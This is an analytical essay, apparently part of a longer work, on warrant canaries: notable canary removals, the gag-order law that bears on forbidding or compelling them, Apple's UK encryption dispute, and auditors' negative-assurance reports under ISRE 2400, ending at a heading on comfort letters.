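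According to EFF's closing report, publishers often updated their canaries days or weeks late, or not at all. They moved them to new web addresses, sometimes without warning, and made small changes in wording or grammar that were hard to interpret. Some canaries disappeared along with the whole website, and others disappeared on their own and later came back unchanged. These problems led to "numerous false alarms". EFF didn't publish a count, so nobody can calculate a lapse rate from the project, but the 1% and 5% in the earlier examples may well be too low for the average canary.

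Almost every canary on the list had its own format. Publishers used plain text, PDFs, images and website banners, and at least one included the day's weather. Some publishers updated their canaries daily, some yearly, and some never. These differences made the canaries hard to monitor automatically.

EFF said it closed Canary Watch because the project had met its goals and run its course, and that nobody had received a court order or government request to shut it down. It also argued that internet users could now do the monitoring, because news had spread so quickly when Reddit's canary disappeared that spring. A removal in 2024 showed that this was too optimistic.

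### Six canaries that changed

| Canary | What changed | What people inferred | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2014 | A sentence denying one kind of secret order was missing from two reports | Apple had received such an order | Probably a new report format |
| Pinterest, 2015 | "0" became "0-249" | At least one national security request | Nothing definite |
| Reddit, 2016 | A new yearly report left out national security letters | A national security letter | Nothing definite |
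| Riseup, 2016–17 | The collective stopped updating | A gag order | Two sealed FBI warrants |
| SpiderOak, 2018 | The company moved to a transparency report | A national security letter | A denial that outsiders couldn't check |
| Ethereum Foundation, 2024 | The canary disappeared from the website | A secret government inquiry | The foundation's own note mentioned one |

Riseup eventually gave its readers the fullest account. In November 2016, they noticed an unexplained error on its canary page, and the collective didn't respond when they asked for an update. In February 2017, it revealed that two sealed FBI warrants had made it impossible to update the canary legally. Readers who had suspected a gag order were right, but any who thought the FBI was after activists, who make up most of Riseup's users, were wrong. The warrants concerned an extortion ring that attacked websites and an account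 that someone was using for ransomware. Riseup later narrowed its canary, probably to prevent this kind of misreading.

In 2013 Apple reported that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, which the government used to obtain business records in secret. In September 2014 journalists noticed that the statement was missing from Apple's two latest half-yearly reports. Its omission from the first had drawn little attention. Wexler (2014), in *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design*, concluded that the removal was probably a false alarm, caused by a change in how Apple reported its figures.

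The Pinterest change is more convincing. EFF reports that the company published "National Security: 0" every quarter from July 2013, then switched to "0-249" for each half of 2015. Companies that use the legal reporting bands report twice a year, so both the new number and the new timetable fit a company that had just received its first request. If Pinterest had received none, it could have kept reporting zero. Still, it could have made the same change without a request if its lawyer preferred the standard format.

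In *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died* (2016), the security expert Bruce Schneier stated as fact that Reddit had received a national security letter. A commenter pointed out that Reddit hadn't deleted anything. Its 2014 report included a statement that it had so far received no such letters, and its 2015 report, a separate document, didn't mention them. Readers can infer nearly as much from an omission as from a deletion, although a court might treat the two differently. Searches for "warrant canary" soon grew about tenfold, an increase EFF attributed mostly to Reddit.

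SpiderOak's canary caused the longest argument. In August 2018 the company announced that it was replacing its canary with a transparency report, which listed zero search warrants, subpoenas, court orders and national security letters. Schneier (2018), in *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*, at first took this as a sign of a secret order. SpiderOak replied that the canary had only changed. Schneier answered that changing a canary amounts to removing it, so the company had either received a national security letter or misunderstood canaries, and no one knew which.

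A SpiderOak employee then tried to settle the matter in the comments under Schneier's post. When one reader pointed out that he had not denied that a letter had arrived, the employee did so. Another reader replied, "I don't believe you!" and a third doubted that an ordinary employee would know. A fourth noted that the latest edition had neither a date nor the usual news snippet, and another thought it obvious that both SpiderOak and EFF were acting under duress.

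The employee couldn't have reassured these users, because a canary attracts people who worry about coerced statements, and they will discount any explanation that a coerced company would also give. SpiderOak's explanation was that canaries were inconsistent across companies and hard for users to verify. This was reasonable and matched what EFF had found, and a botched change of policy seems at least as likely as a secret order. If SpiderOak wanted to retire its canary, it should have announced the date beforehand in a signed edition and then kept to it.

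The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, removed its canary on February 26, 2024. According to Blockworks' *Ethereum Foundation removes warrant canary after 'voluntary enquiry from a state authority'*, a web developer wrote alongside the change to the site's code that the foundation had received "a voluntary enquiry from a state authority that included a requirement for confidentiality". That is much more than a canary normally reveals, but the public took weeks to notice. Someone has to check a canary for changes, and since Canary Watch closed, users have mostly had to rely on volunteers.

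Six well-known cases can't provide a false alarm rate, because they are the disappearances that drew attention. The dozens of canaries that lapsed because somebody forgot about them left little record.

### What one removal says about scale

Even when a canary's removal does mean that an order was received, it reveals little about how many users the order affects. After Reddit's canary disappeared, Schneier pointed out that a national security letter can affect a single user or millions, and said he couldn't think of anything useful to do with the news.

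*An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (Bellon, Haller and colleagues, 2025) combines government statistics, company reports and letters that companies published after their gags ended. A letter can contain several requests for information, such as for different email addresses. The FBI can also send several letters about one person, for example to a phone company, an email provider and a bank. From 2015 on, it made an average of 3.8 requests per target. The researchers also found one letter number, NSL-19-483160, that the government used for both Google and Apple.

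Two removed canaries could result from the same letter. Once a company can no longer truthfully say it has never received a letter, it has no statement left to withdraw when another arrives, so a single removed canary could reflect one letter or hundreds.

Canaries also cover only a small and unusual share of national security letters. Wexler notes that the FBI issued more than 15,000 such letters about Americans in 2012. If all 70 or so canaries on Canary Watch had been removed in such a year, each because of one letter, they would have accounted for less than half a percent of the total. Bellon and colleagues found that, among companies that publish figures, telephone companies such as AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon receive the most letters. An encrypted backup service may be a poor guide to what happens at those companies.

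The government's yearly totals are a much better guide to scale, although they don't name companies. They also need checking, as Bellon and colleagues reported errors in the official data that the government then corrected. The researchers took this as a sign that few outsiders had been auditing the numbers.

### Disclosure by design

Wexler noted that a product can work like a canary, without any written statement, if the company builds it so that obeying a secret order requires a change users can see. She called this "disclosure by design" and predicted that companies would come to prefer it to canaries and detailed transparency reports.

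One of Wexler's examples is a tripwire that alerts users whenever anyone opens their data. A company under a secret order must either set off the alert or disable the tripwire first. To detect a disabled tripwire, a user can hire someone to open the data regularly and check that the alert still arrives. Wexler concedes that such a system is only as trustworthy as the company that runs it.

A real example is Lavabit, an email service that Ladar Levison ran and had designed to resist secret monitoring. In 2013 he received government orders for customer records, along with a ban on discussing them, and shut his servers down. He posted a message complaining that Congress had passed laws against speaking out in situations like his. Journalists soon worked out that he was probably fighting a secret order, though they couldn't tell what kind. The shutdown was informative because it destroyed his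 own business, which made a clerical error an unlikely explanation.

A company can send the same signal more easily if it publishes its full design. Wexler discusses the messaging service Wickr, whose founder said that it had no backdoors and nothing to hand over in response to a subpoena. If outside experts could inspect Wickr's design before and after a change, they could see if it had become less secure. She also mentions the iPhone 6, whose passcode Apple advertised that it couldn't bypass. If Apple suddenly withdrew that claim, users might deduce that a government had forced it to weaken its own security.

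A feature has one big advantage over a signed statement: nobody has to remember to renew it, so innocent lapses should be rarer. However, companies do drop features for ordinary commercial reasons, and a dishonest or coerced company could keep a feature's name in the menu while weakening the feature itself.

### Apple's withdrawal of Advanced Data Protection in Britain

In February 2025, ten years after Wexler's essay, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain but kept it everywhere else. This feature keeps the keys to most iCloud data on the user's own devices. Without it, Apple holds the keys to backups and photos and can decrypt them for the police. In January, the British government had given Apple a technical capability notice, an order that makes a company maintain the ability to help with investigations. Liberty (2026), a civil rights group challenging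 the government's power to issue these notices, explains that recipients may not reveal them.

People correctly inferred the reason for Apple's UK restriction, which Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026) describes as something "everyone knew". It was obvious because a technical fault or a commercial decision would hardly have affected only the UK.

The case is a flawed test of Wexler's idea, though, because The Washington Post had reported the order earlier that month, so users didn't have to deduce it from a missing setting. We can't know how many would have guessed correctly without the leak. The withdrawal did make the report much more credible, and it showed what Apple had decided to do. EFF (2025) describes the choice as between building a backdoor and blocking the feature for British users, and Apple blocked it. The withdrawal didn't show what the notice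 required or whether the government was satisfied.

The missing feature was much less useful as a signal after that. On August 19, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. New British users still couldn't turn the feature on, perhaps because the order was still in force or perhaps because Apple was slow to restore it. On October 1, the Financial Times reported that the British government had issued a new order in September, which EFF describes as allegedly limited to British users. Apple couldn't withdraw the feature a second time, so the second order had no visible effect. A canary that promises "no warrants, ever" has the same weakness.

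### Which other companies denied it

If Apple had received a notice, other companies might have too. The office of US Senator Ron Wyden asked three of them, and Wyden (2025) set out their answers in a letter to Gabbard on July 28:

- Apple answered that if it had received a notice, British law would bar it from telling Congress.
- Google didn't answer the question, and stated only that if it had received a notice, it couldn't disclose the fact.
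- Meta replied on March 17, "we have not received an order to backdoor our encrypted services".

Google's refusal to deny that it had received a UK encryption order caused alarm. The refusal had already made news in March, when Dissent's *Google refuses to deny it received encryption order from UK government* (2025) relayed a report from the news site The Record. Wyden explained that the stakes were higher than in Apple's case because few Apple customers switch on Advanced Data Protection, while Google encrypts the backups of billions of Android users by default. After Wyden's July letter, the campaigners at Open Rights Group issued a press release about the refusal. Their *Senator calls for US to pressure UK over Attacks on Encryption* (2025) acknowledges that the group had revised the release, including its headline, by July 31 because Google had responded. TechSpot's *Google says it never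 received a UK demand for encryption backdoor* reports Google's statement that it had not received any such demand.

Apple and Google had given practically the same answer, although Apple had received a notice and Google, by its own account, had not. The answer was no evidence either way, because a cautious legal department has good reason to neither confirm nor deny a notice, whatever the facts. But Meta had shown that a company without a notice could deny having one, so people read the answer as a near-confession, just as Grossman's buyers assume the worst of an unlabeled box of apples.

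Google and Meta can no longer give that answer without arousing suspicion, so both have in effect started warrant canaries, probably without wanting to and with no publication schedule. Meta's denial covers only orders up to March 17, 2025, to backdoor its encrypted services "like that reported about Apple", so it does not extend to 2026.

### Where the dispute stands

The British government refused to confirm the notice for almost two years. As late as February 5, 2026, the ICO, Britain's information regulator, upheld that refusal in a freedom of information case, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026).

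Apple, meanwhile, was challenging the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance. The government asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. Privacy International and Liberty then brought their own case. In Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action*, Privacy International's top lawyer complained of being "forced to sustain the fiction that the order does not exist". Apple's first claim ended after an unspecified "change of circumstances", and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

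On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026, quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The three judges rejected the government's argument that confirming the notice would damage national security.

The government had undermined its own secrecy. According to *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the judges found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorized the briefings behind newspaper stories about the order. The judges also noted that people could find out about the order by asking Google's chatbot. The government had also let Apple brief senior US officials. Carmichael and colleagues cite a letter in which Wyden and a congressman reported that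 Apple had permission to brief the Vice President and the Attorney General, but not to discuss the matter further with Congress.

The notice is still secret, and no court has decided whether it is lawful. The full hearing will probably take place in the first half of 2027. Stanciuc reports that Apple is challenging the notice on five grounds, and that the tribunal can decide two entirely in public: whether the power covers interception outside Britain, and whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. A government spokesperson told Martin that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so".

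The ruling has so far changed nothing for British users. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (anoni.net, 2026) reports that new users in Britain still couldn't turn on Advanced Data Protection as of November 21. Those who already had it will have to switch it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but Apple had not set a deadline.

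## Whether the law can forbid a canary or force it to continue

Apple withdrew its British feature in full view and nobody stopped it. But a government that wants to keep an order secret could try to stop a company from sending such a signal. With a written canary, this leads to a legal puzzle:

1. A company publishes a canary.
2. A secret order arrives with a gag.
3. If the company drops the canary, readers will infer that an order has arrived, which is what the gag is meant to prevent.
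4. If the government makes the company keep publishing the canary, the company has to tell its customers something false.

Either a company can get around a gag order by setting up a canary in advance, or the government can force the company to keep publishing a canary that has become false. No court is known to have decided which.

### What American gag orders forbid

Whether the law can forbid a canary or force it to continue may depend on the type of order, because the wording of the ban varies. The recipient of a national security letter may not "disclose to any person" that the FBI has sought or obtained the information. Under the Stored Communications Act, which covers criminal investigations, a judge can order a company "not to notify any other person" of a warrant or subpoena. A company could argue that it neither discloses nor notifies when it merely stops repeating its canary statement.

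That argument is much weaker for orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created the secret surveillance court. Recipients generally have to protect the secrecy of the surveillance, and it is hard to see how deleting a canary does that.

The penalties also differ. A gag under the Stored Communications Act is a court order, so a judge can punish a breach as contempt. The FBI imposes the gag on a national security letter, and a judge normally becomes involved only if someone goes to court. Violating the FBI's gag is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years, but only if the person did it knowingly and intended to obstruct an investigation or court case. A company that wanted only to warn the public could deny that intent.

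### The case against compelled lies

In *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design*, Wexler argued that a forced canary should face strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply to limits on speech. The government must show that it is pursuing a compelling interest and that no less restrictive method would work about as well. Outside commercial speech such as advertising, the test already applies when the government forces people to say true things to spread a message. Wexler reasoned that it must then apply to forced lies too. EFF has also argued since 2014 that the government can't make a company publish a false canary.

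Judges may also find a forced lie more offensive than forced silence. Just Security's *Twitter's First Amendment Suit & the Warrant-Canary Question* cites a 2011 opinion by appeals judge Robert Sack, who suggested that the Constitution might limit compelled speech more strictly than compelled silence. Sack doubted that Galileo's trial would be as infamous if the Church had only forbidden him to say the earth moves, rather than making him declare that it doesn't.

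The strength of this argument depends on how the company worded its canary. "We have never received a secret order" becomes false when an order arrives, so a ban on editing the page would force the company to keep telling a lie. "As of June 1, we have received no secret orders" stays true, so a ban on deleting it compels no lie. But that ban would help the government little, because readers will be looking for the next edition. To hide the order from them, the government would have to make someone write, date and sign a new false statement. Publishers who date and sign their canaries therefore have a stronger legal argument, and their canaries are also more informative.

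### The case for treating removal as a breach

The reply is that courts can enforce the purpose of an order. Suppose a bank clerk tells a friend, "If I ever stop wearing my red scarf, the police have asked about your account." If the police come and the clerk leaves the scarf at home, the clerk has told the friend about the inquiry. A canary publisher makes the same arrangement with the public, and often explains in writing what its silence will mean. A judge could find that the company had disclosed the order and hold it in contempt.

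This approach also partly avoids the question of compelled speech. The government wouldn't need an order to keep the canary going. It could wait for the canary to vanish and then seek a penalty for the disclosure. The company would answer that a penalty for telling the truth by silence amounts to an order to lie.​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​

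Wexler conceded much of this. She wrote that if courts uphold the gags, they should probably also allow the government to require false canaries, since the gags would have passed the harder test. Courts have mostly upheld the gags since then.

The first case could also go badly for canaries. As Just Security points out, the government would probably go to court only when it had strong reasons for secrecy, and the company wouldn't know what those reasons were.

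### Why "0–249" hides the difference between none and some

Wexler thought companies had a good answer to the government's demand for secrecy: the government already lets them report orders in bands, so it could let a canary publisher switch to a band instead of lying. Until 2014, the government classified even the total number of national security orders a company had received. It relaxed this after Edward Snowden's leaks, and Congress wrote a wider set of options into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015:

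| How often | What the company counts | Lowest band |
|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | Letters and surveillance orders separately, with some further detail | 0–999 |
| Twice a year | Letters and surveillance orders separately | 0–499 |
| Twice a year | Everything together | 0–249 |
| Once a year | Everything together | 0–99 |

The lowest reporting band always includes zero. *Twitter, Inc. v. Merrick Garland* (Bress and VanDyke, 2023) gives the example of a company with one surveillance order for the content of messages, three for other data, and no national security letters. Under the second option, it would report "0–499" for each of the three categories and couldn't say that it had received no letters.

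This is a problem for canaries that list several kinds of order separately, as attrition.org's does. After receiving its first surveillance order, the site might have no right to keep stating that it has received zero national security letters.

The bands apply to companies that are under a gag. A company that has never received an order can say so, which is why a switch to a band is so revealing. A band conceals the difference between none and some only if companies with none use it too, just as officials who neither confirm nor deny must give that response to everyone. The government seems to have understood this, since it maintained in 2014, according to Twitter's complaint, that even companies with no orders could not report zero.

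Still, the Act expressly permits a gagged company to publish a numerical range, so replacing "zero" with "0–249", as Pinterest did, is probably the safest legal way to end a canary. The Act also lets the government and a company agree on another form of publication.

### The first rulings on national security letters

The appeals courts have ruled on gags many times but not on a canary. The first major gag case began in 2004, when Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet provider, challenged a national security letter. He had to sue as "John Doe" and could not reveal his identity until 2010.

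The court in *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey* (Newman, 2008) held on December 15, 2008, that the gag was constitutional only if the government took on the burden of going to court. The opinion suggested giving the recipient about ten days to object, the government 30 days after that to ask a judge to keep the gag, and the judge 60 days to decide. The government must also give a good reason for secrecy. Under the law as Congress had written it, judges had to accept a senior official's word unless it was in bad faith, which the court thought would turn them into "petty functionaries". The government let the ruling stand, according to a press release from the NYCLU, a New York civil liberties group.

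Newman's court could not agree on how strict the test should be. One reason for leniency was that gag recipients, unlike film distributors, were not people who "customarily wish to exercise rights of free expression". Perhaps three recipients had challenged a gag by then. Wexler argued that canaries weaken this reasoning, because their publishers are already speaking to the public when the gag interrupts them. Canaries also weaken the government's claim that gags cover only what a company learned from the government, since the company wrote its canary before the government contacted it.

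In California, a trial judge struck down the gag provisions in 2013, but Congress then changed the law and the case started again. EFF represented the phone company CREDO Mobile and the internet company Cloudflare, largely in secret. The companies lost in July 2017. Ikuta and Murguia (2022) upheld the law under strict scrutiny in *In re National Security Letter*, the version of that ruling amended in May 2022. Under the law, a senior FBI official has to certify that disclosure may cause one of four listed harms, such as danger to someone's life, and a recipient who objects can make the government go to court within 30 days.

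Later that month, the same appeals court ruled that judges don't have to review indefinite gags periodically. But recipients can ask for a review as often as they like (Berg, 2022, *9th Circ. Says Courts Needn't Initiate Security Letter Reviews*).

Under the 2022 ruling, the FBI has to consider each recipient individually and may take into account how many customers it has. A suspect learns little if a phone company with 100 million customers reveals that it has received a letter, but may well guess who the target is if an email service with 200 customers does so. This could matter a great deal for canaries, because it makes the government's case for secrecy strongest against small services, and many canary publishers are small.

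### Twitter's ten-year suit

Twitter came closest to getting a ruling on canaries. On April 1, 2014, it sent the FBI a draft report on the orders it had received in the second half of 2013. It wanted to publish exact numbers, including any zeros, or narrow bands starting at one, such as 1–24. In September the FBI replied that the details were classified. Twitter could say that only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of its users were affected, but not give figures.

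Twitter sued the government in October 2014. Just Security suggested that Twitter cared about being able to report zero secret demands because most tweets are public, so the government had little reason to demand its data in secret. By reporting zero, Twitter could have told users that it differed from rivals reporting "0–999". But the suit concerned only whether a company may publish a true statement, so it could not settle whether the government can force a company to publish a false one.

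The trial judge at first found the FBI's evidence too general, then changed her mind after reading a more detailed classified statement. Twitter's lead lawyer passed a background check for a security clearance, but the government still refused to show him the evidence, saying he had no need to know it.

On March 6, 2023, the appeals court ruled for the government. Bress and VanDyke applied strict scrutiny and accepted the FBI's argument that exact figures would show adversaries which services were safe to use. On this view, a zero is as sensitive as a large number, because it reveals that nobody is watching the service. The ruling also weakens Wexler's hope that the bands would help canary publishers, because the judges accepted that the government may conceal whether a company has received a certain kind of order.

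The opinion is close to a no-problem statement, because the judges wrote that they were satisfied by classified material they could not describe, and that their conclusion depended principally on it. VanDyke, in a separate opinion, thought the public evidence was enough. EFF called the ruling "disappointing, dangerous". According to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on January 8, 2024. That ended the suit after more than nine years.

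### Gags in criminal cases

Meanwhile, Twitter, which became X in 2023, was fighting gag orders under the Stored Communications Act in Washington. In January 2023, prosecutors obtained a warrant for data from Donald Trump's account and an order that barred Twitter from telling anyone about the warrant for 180 days. Twitter refused to hand over the data until a judge had ruled on the gag order. It finished handing over the data three days late. The fine started at $50,000 and doubled daily, so Twitter owed $350,000.

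That fine was for the delay, not for speech, but it gives an idea of what contempt can cost. *In re: Sealed Case* (Pan, 2023) upheld both the fine and the gag in July 2023. The court assumed that strict scrutiny applied and found that the gag met it, partly because the gag was temporary and Twitter could still criticize gag orders in general. The Supreme Court refused to hear X's appeal (JURIST, *US Supreme Court denies X appeal challenging constitutionality of nondisclosure order*, 2024).

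Twitter had proposed telling Trump or his representatives about parts of the warrant. The judges rejected this because the gag order was meant to avoid alerting him. They would presumably be even less willing to accept a personal canary, such as a line in each user's settings that reads "nobody has requested your data".

X did win a challenge in July 2025 to a gag order issued by a magistrate judge. Prosecutors could attach the order to any subpoena in one investigation for a year if they decided that secrecy was necessary. *In re: Sealed Case* (Garcia, 2025) held that the order violated the Stored Communications Act, because the Act requires the judge to find a reason for secrecy and the judge had left that decision to the prosecutors. The court did not rule on X's free speech argument or on whether a narrower order covering future subpoenas might be lawful.

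The public will often be unable to check whether judges follow this rule. On February 3, 2026, the same court kept most applications for a series of gag orders under seal, although the investigation had closed long before. Rosen and Sujeeth (2026) conclude in *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox* that the best time to challenge a gag is when it arrives, and that broader reform would have to come from Congress. Akintola (2025) reports in *X's Win in Federal Court Is a Victory for Free Speech* that bills to curb the orders had repeatedly failed by mid-2025.

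### Australia's ban and Britain's secret notices

Australia has banned one kind of canary. Under a 2015 amendment to its Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act, the authorities need a journalist information warrant before they search a journalist's phone or internet records to identify a source. With limited exceptions, anyone who discloses information about the "existence or non-existence" of such a warrant can go to prison for two years.

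Because the ban covers a warrant's "non-existence", an Australian newspaper can't announce that no such warrant covers its reporters, even if it somehow knows this to be true. It therefore never has a canary to remove, and the government never has to compel a lie. The result is the policy of neither confirming nor denying, except that Parliament has imposed it on everyone, not just officials. The ban applies only to this type of warrant, so it does not outlaw canaries about other orders.

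British law is narrower. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a company that receives a technical capability notice may not disclose its "existence or contents" without the government's permission. The ban applies only to recipients and their staff, so a company without a notice can deny having one, as Meta did. As in the United States, the first denial is legal, but it is unclear whether removing it later counts as a disclosure.

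### Liability for keeping up a false canary

A company under a gag might decide that the safest response is to keep its canary posted. But the canary would then be a false statement to customers, which carries its own legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, can act against "deceptive" business practices, including claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. A false canary seems to meet that test, since people who read canaries often rely heavily on them when choosing an email or backup service.

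The FTC has acted on similar claims. In 2020 it accused the video company Zoom of promising stronger encryption than it provided, and Zoom settled. The FTC would find it harder to act against a volunteer project or charity that published a false canary, because its powers mostly cover businesses run for profit.

The Stored Communications Act protects companies from lawsuits for giving data to the government as the Act prescribes, but it contains no similar protection for lying to customers about the disclosure. A company that kept publishing its canary because a judge had ordered it to would have a strong defense, though perhaps one it couldn't explain in public. A company that kept publishing it out of caution would be in a worse position, because it would have chosen to lie when it could have asked a judge for permission to stop.

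Few companies are likely to face such a claim, because customers can't sue over a lie they don't know about. Merrill's gag kept even his name secret for six years. The risk is more realistic once a gag ends and customers can compare the company's old canaries with the date on the order.

### State gags and private contracts

Much of this trouble arises because a company gagged by the state didn't agree to the gag, can't choose its wording and may face prison for breaching it. Newman distinguished such gags from agreed secrecy in 2008, after the government compared gagged internet providers to former CIA employees, whom courts have held to their secrecy obligations. The court rejected the comparison because the provider had had no relevant dealings with the government before the letter arrived.

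A private confidentiality contract is more like the CIA employee's position, because both sides sign before anyone sees a secret. They can agree in advance on the exact sentence the recipient may publish, the dates for publishing it, and the circumstances in which the recipient would withdraw it. They can also agree that withdrawal is not a breach, which removes the third step of the puzzle. If the recipient breaks the contract, the usual remedy is money or a court order to stop, rather than a criminal charge.

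The freedom to negotiate can also leave the party bound to secrecy worse off. The First Amendment restricts the government, so it gives little help to someone who has privately promised to stay silent. A company with more bargaining power can insist on approving every word, or forbid the other side to announce that it has withdrawn an assurance. American courts can refuse to enforce a promise to deceive the public, but a promise merely to keep quiet is usually valid. An outside evaluator of an AI company therefore has its best chance of securing the right to withdraw an all-clear while it is still negotiating the contract.

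## Auditors' negative assurance

Before starting a review, accountants secure the right to change the wording of their report. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Review Engagements 2400 (Revised)* (2012), they agree terms with the client that describe the expected report and warn that the actual report may differ. The client therefore can't complain later if it doesn't receive the clean report it expected.

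The all-clear itself contains very little. Someone who had never opened the accounts could truthfully write that "nothing has come to our attention". The profession has dealt with this by attaching conditions to the sentence, so that accountants may use it only after a certain amount of work. Three international standards contain most of these conditions:

- ISRE 2400 covers reviews of accounts by an accountant who isn't the company's auditor. Small companies often buy one in place of a full audit.
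- ISRE 2410 covers half-year and quarterly reviews by the company's own auditor, such as PwC's review of HSBC.
- ISAE 3000 covers most other subjects, such as a company's controls over its customers' data.

### From acceptance to signature

An accountant working under ISRE 2400 must turn down a review if the necessary information will probably be missing or unreliable, if doubts about the managers' integrity are likely to affect the work, or if management wants to restrict the review so tightly that the accountant expects to reach no conclusion. Management must promise access to all the relevant information it knows of and to any employee the accountant wants to question.

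The accountant then sets a materiality level, roughly the size of error that could change a reader's decisions, and works out where errors that large are likely to arise. Next, the accountant asks questions and runs plausibility checks, which the standard calls inquiry and analytical procedures and which make up most of a review.

The standard requires the accountant to ask management, among other things, how it makes its estimates, what business the company does with related parties such as directors' families, which large transactions took place near the end of the period, and whether anyone suspects fraud.

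Suppose a retailer reports half-year sales of £100 million, and its gross margin has risen from 30% to 36%, adding £6 million of profit. In an analytical procedure, the accountant asks what caused the increase. If the finance director says a supplier cut its prices, the accountant can check whether the cost of new inventory fell at the same time.

In a full audit, the auditor normally writes to customers to confirm what they owe, watches staff count the inventory, and traces a sample of sales back to delivery records. A review usually includes none of this. A retailer that invented sales at its normal margin and a believable growth rate might well pass a review, because the figures would be consistent with each other and the accountant would be questioning the people who made them up.

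ISCA, Singapore's accountancy institute, warns that a review may not suit banks and insurers, because questions and comparisons alone may not reduce the risk of error enough. PwC could sensibly review HSBC's figures because it also audits the bank every year. The IAASB likewise says of its draft of ISRE 2410 that the company's auditor starts with knowledge of the business and its controls that an outside reviewer lacks.

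Before the accountant signs, management must confirm in writing that it has handed over all relevant information and recorded every transaction. If it won't, the accountant must decline to give a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw.

### What triggers further work

Under ISRE 2400, an accountant who comes to believe that the accounts may contain a material error has to keep working until they can conclude either that the matter probably isn't a material error or that it is. Without this rule, an accountant who suspected an error but wasn't sure of it could argue that nothing had yet caused them to "believe" the accounts were wrong, and sign.

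In the retailer's case, the accountant might ask for the supplier's new price list. If the list shows lower prices, the accountant need not ask further. If it shows the old prices, the accountant probably has a misstatement to report. If nobody can produce the list and the sum could be material, the accountant has to report the lack of evidence.

The IAASB uses a similar trigger in ISAE 3000. When it consulted on the current version, some respondents worried that the words "may be materially misstated" would force accountants to investigate remote possibilities. The board kept the words, and its staff explained in the *Basis for Conclusions* (2013) that a general awareness of risk isn't enough and that the accountant must have come across a particular matter that creates the belief.

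The current version of ISRE 2410, from 2005, requires auditors to ask about fraud and lawbreaking but has no specific requirements for what they should do if they find any. The IAASB has proposed such requirements in its 2026 draft. It expects to approve the final text in June 2027 and to allow at least 18 months before the new rules apply, so investors probably won't see reviews under them before 2029.

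### The American version

American auditors use different wording for the same purpose. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, gives a sample report in *AS 4105*. In it, the auditor writes, "we are not aware of any material modifications that should be made" to the quarterly figures.

Investors rarely see the auditor's negative assurance. Listed companies in the United States must have their quarterly figures reviewed, but they have to publish the auditor's report only if they state that a review took place. When the auditor finds no problems, the quarterly report therefore usually contains no statement from the auditor. Investors can still infer some information from this, because a company can't properly file its quarterly report until the auditor has finished the review.

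### What an auditor may reveal

The accounting profession's international ethics code bars accountants from disclosing a client's information outside the firm without permission, unless a law or professional rule requires or allows it. An auditor who finds a minor false expense claim can report it to the client's managers or board, but can't normally tell investors.

When an error is material, ISRE 2400 says the accountant must describe it in the report and, if practicable, quantify it. If the company has omitted information that the accounting rules require, the accountant should normally supply it, unless the law forbids this. A client that hires an accountant therefore agrees in advance to the public disclosure of certain secrets.

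Suspected lawbreaking is harder. The accountant must raise it with senior management or the board, then work out whether it has a duty to report the suspicion outside the company, which depends heavily on national law. Banks' auditors, for instance, often have a duty to alert the regulator, but the public may never hear about the alert.

ISRE 2400 requires an accountant to withdraw, where the law permits, if management blocks access to evidence after the review has started and any undetected errors could affect the accounts as a whole. Readers then get no report and may not learn why.

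Other rules make this difficult for listed companies to hide. An American listed company must announce within four business days that its auditor has resigned, describe certain disagreements, and file a letter in which the auditor states whether it agrees with the company's account. A British listed company that publishes half-year figures without a review must disclose that they weren't reviewed. These rules don't protect a small private company's bank, but ISRE 2400 does at least forbid the accountant to downgrade a review to a job with no assurance partway through without a reasonable justification.

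### The ladder of conclusions

Riseup's readers had to guess what an out-of-date canary meant. Readers of a review report can look up what a change of wording means, because ISRE 2400 prescribes the main phrases for each kind of conclusion:

| Conclusion | When the accountant must use it | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | It has enough evidence and knows of no material error | "Nothing has come to our attention" |
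| Qualified | An error or a gap in the evidence is material but confined to part of the accounts | "Except for", then the standard sentence |
| Adverse | Material errors affect the accounts as a whole | The accounts "do not present fairly" the company's position |
| Disclaimer | Missing evidence could conceal errors that affect the accounts as a whole | The accountant "does not express a conclusion" |

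An accountant who qualifies a conclusion after finding an error writes "except for the effects of the matter(s)", or "except for the possible effects" if the reason is that they couldn't get enough evidence. In either case, the accountant must give the reason in a separate paragraph.

In an adverse conclusion, the accountant states directly that the accounts are wrong, rather than reporting what did or didn't come to its attention. Negative wording limits how much an accountant has to claim when it has found nothing, but it doesn't let the accountant avoid reporting a serious problem.

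The ladder also lets the accountant respond in proportion to the problem. Someone who can only publish an all-clear or withhold it may hesitate to withhold it over a moderate problem. A reviewer who doubts one inventory figure can qualify the conclusion on that figure and leave the rest unchanged.

ISAE 3000 offers the same kinds of conclusion but leaves more of the wording to the accountant. The IAASB saw no merit in a fixed sentence for a standard that covers so many subjects. Without one, a reader can't easily tell whether a difference in wording is a warning or a matter of style.

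### Comfort letters

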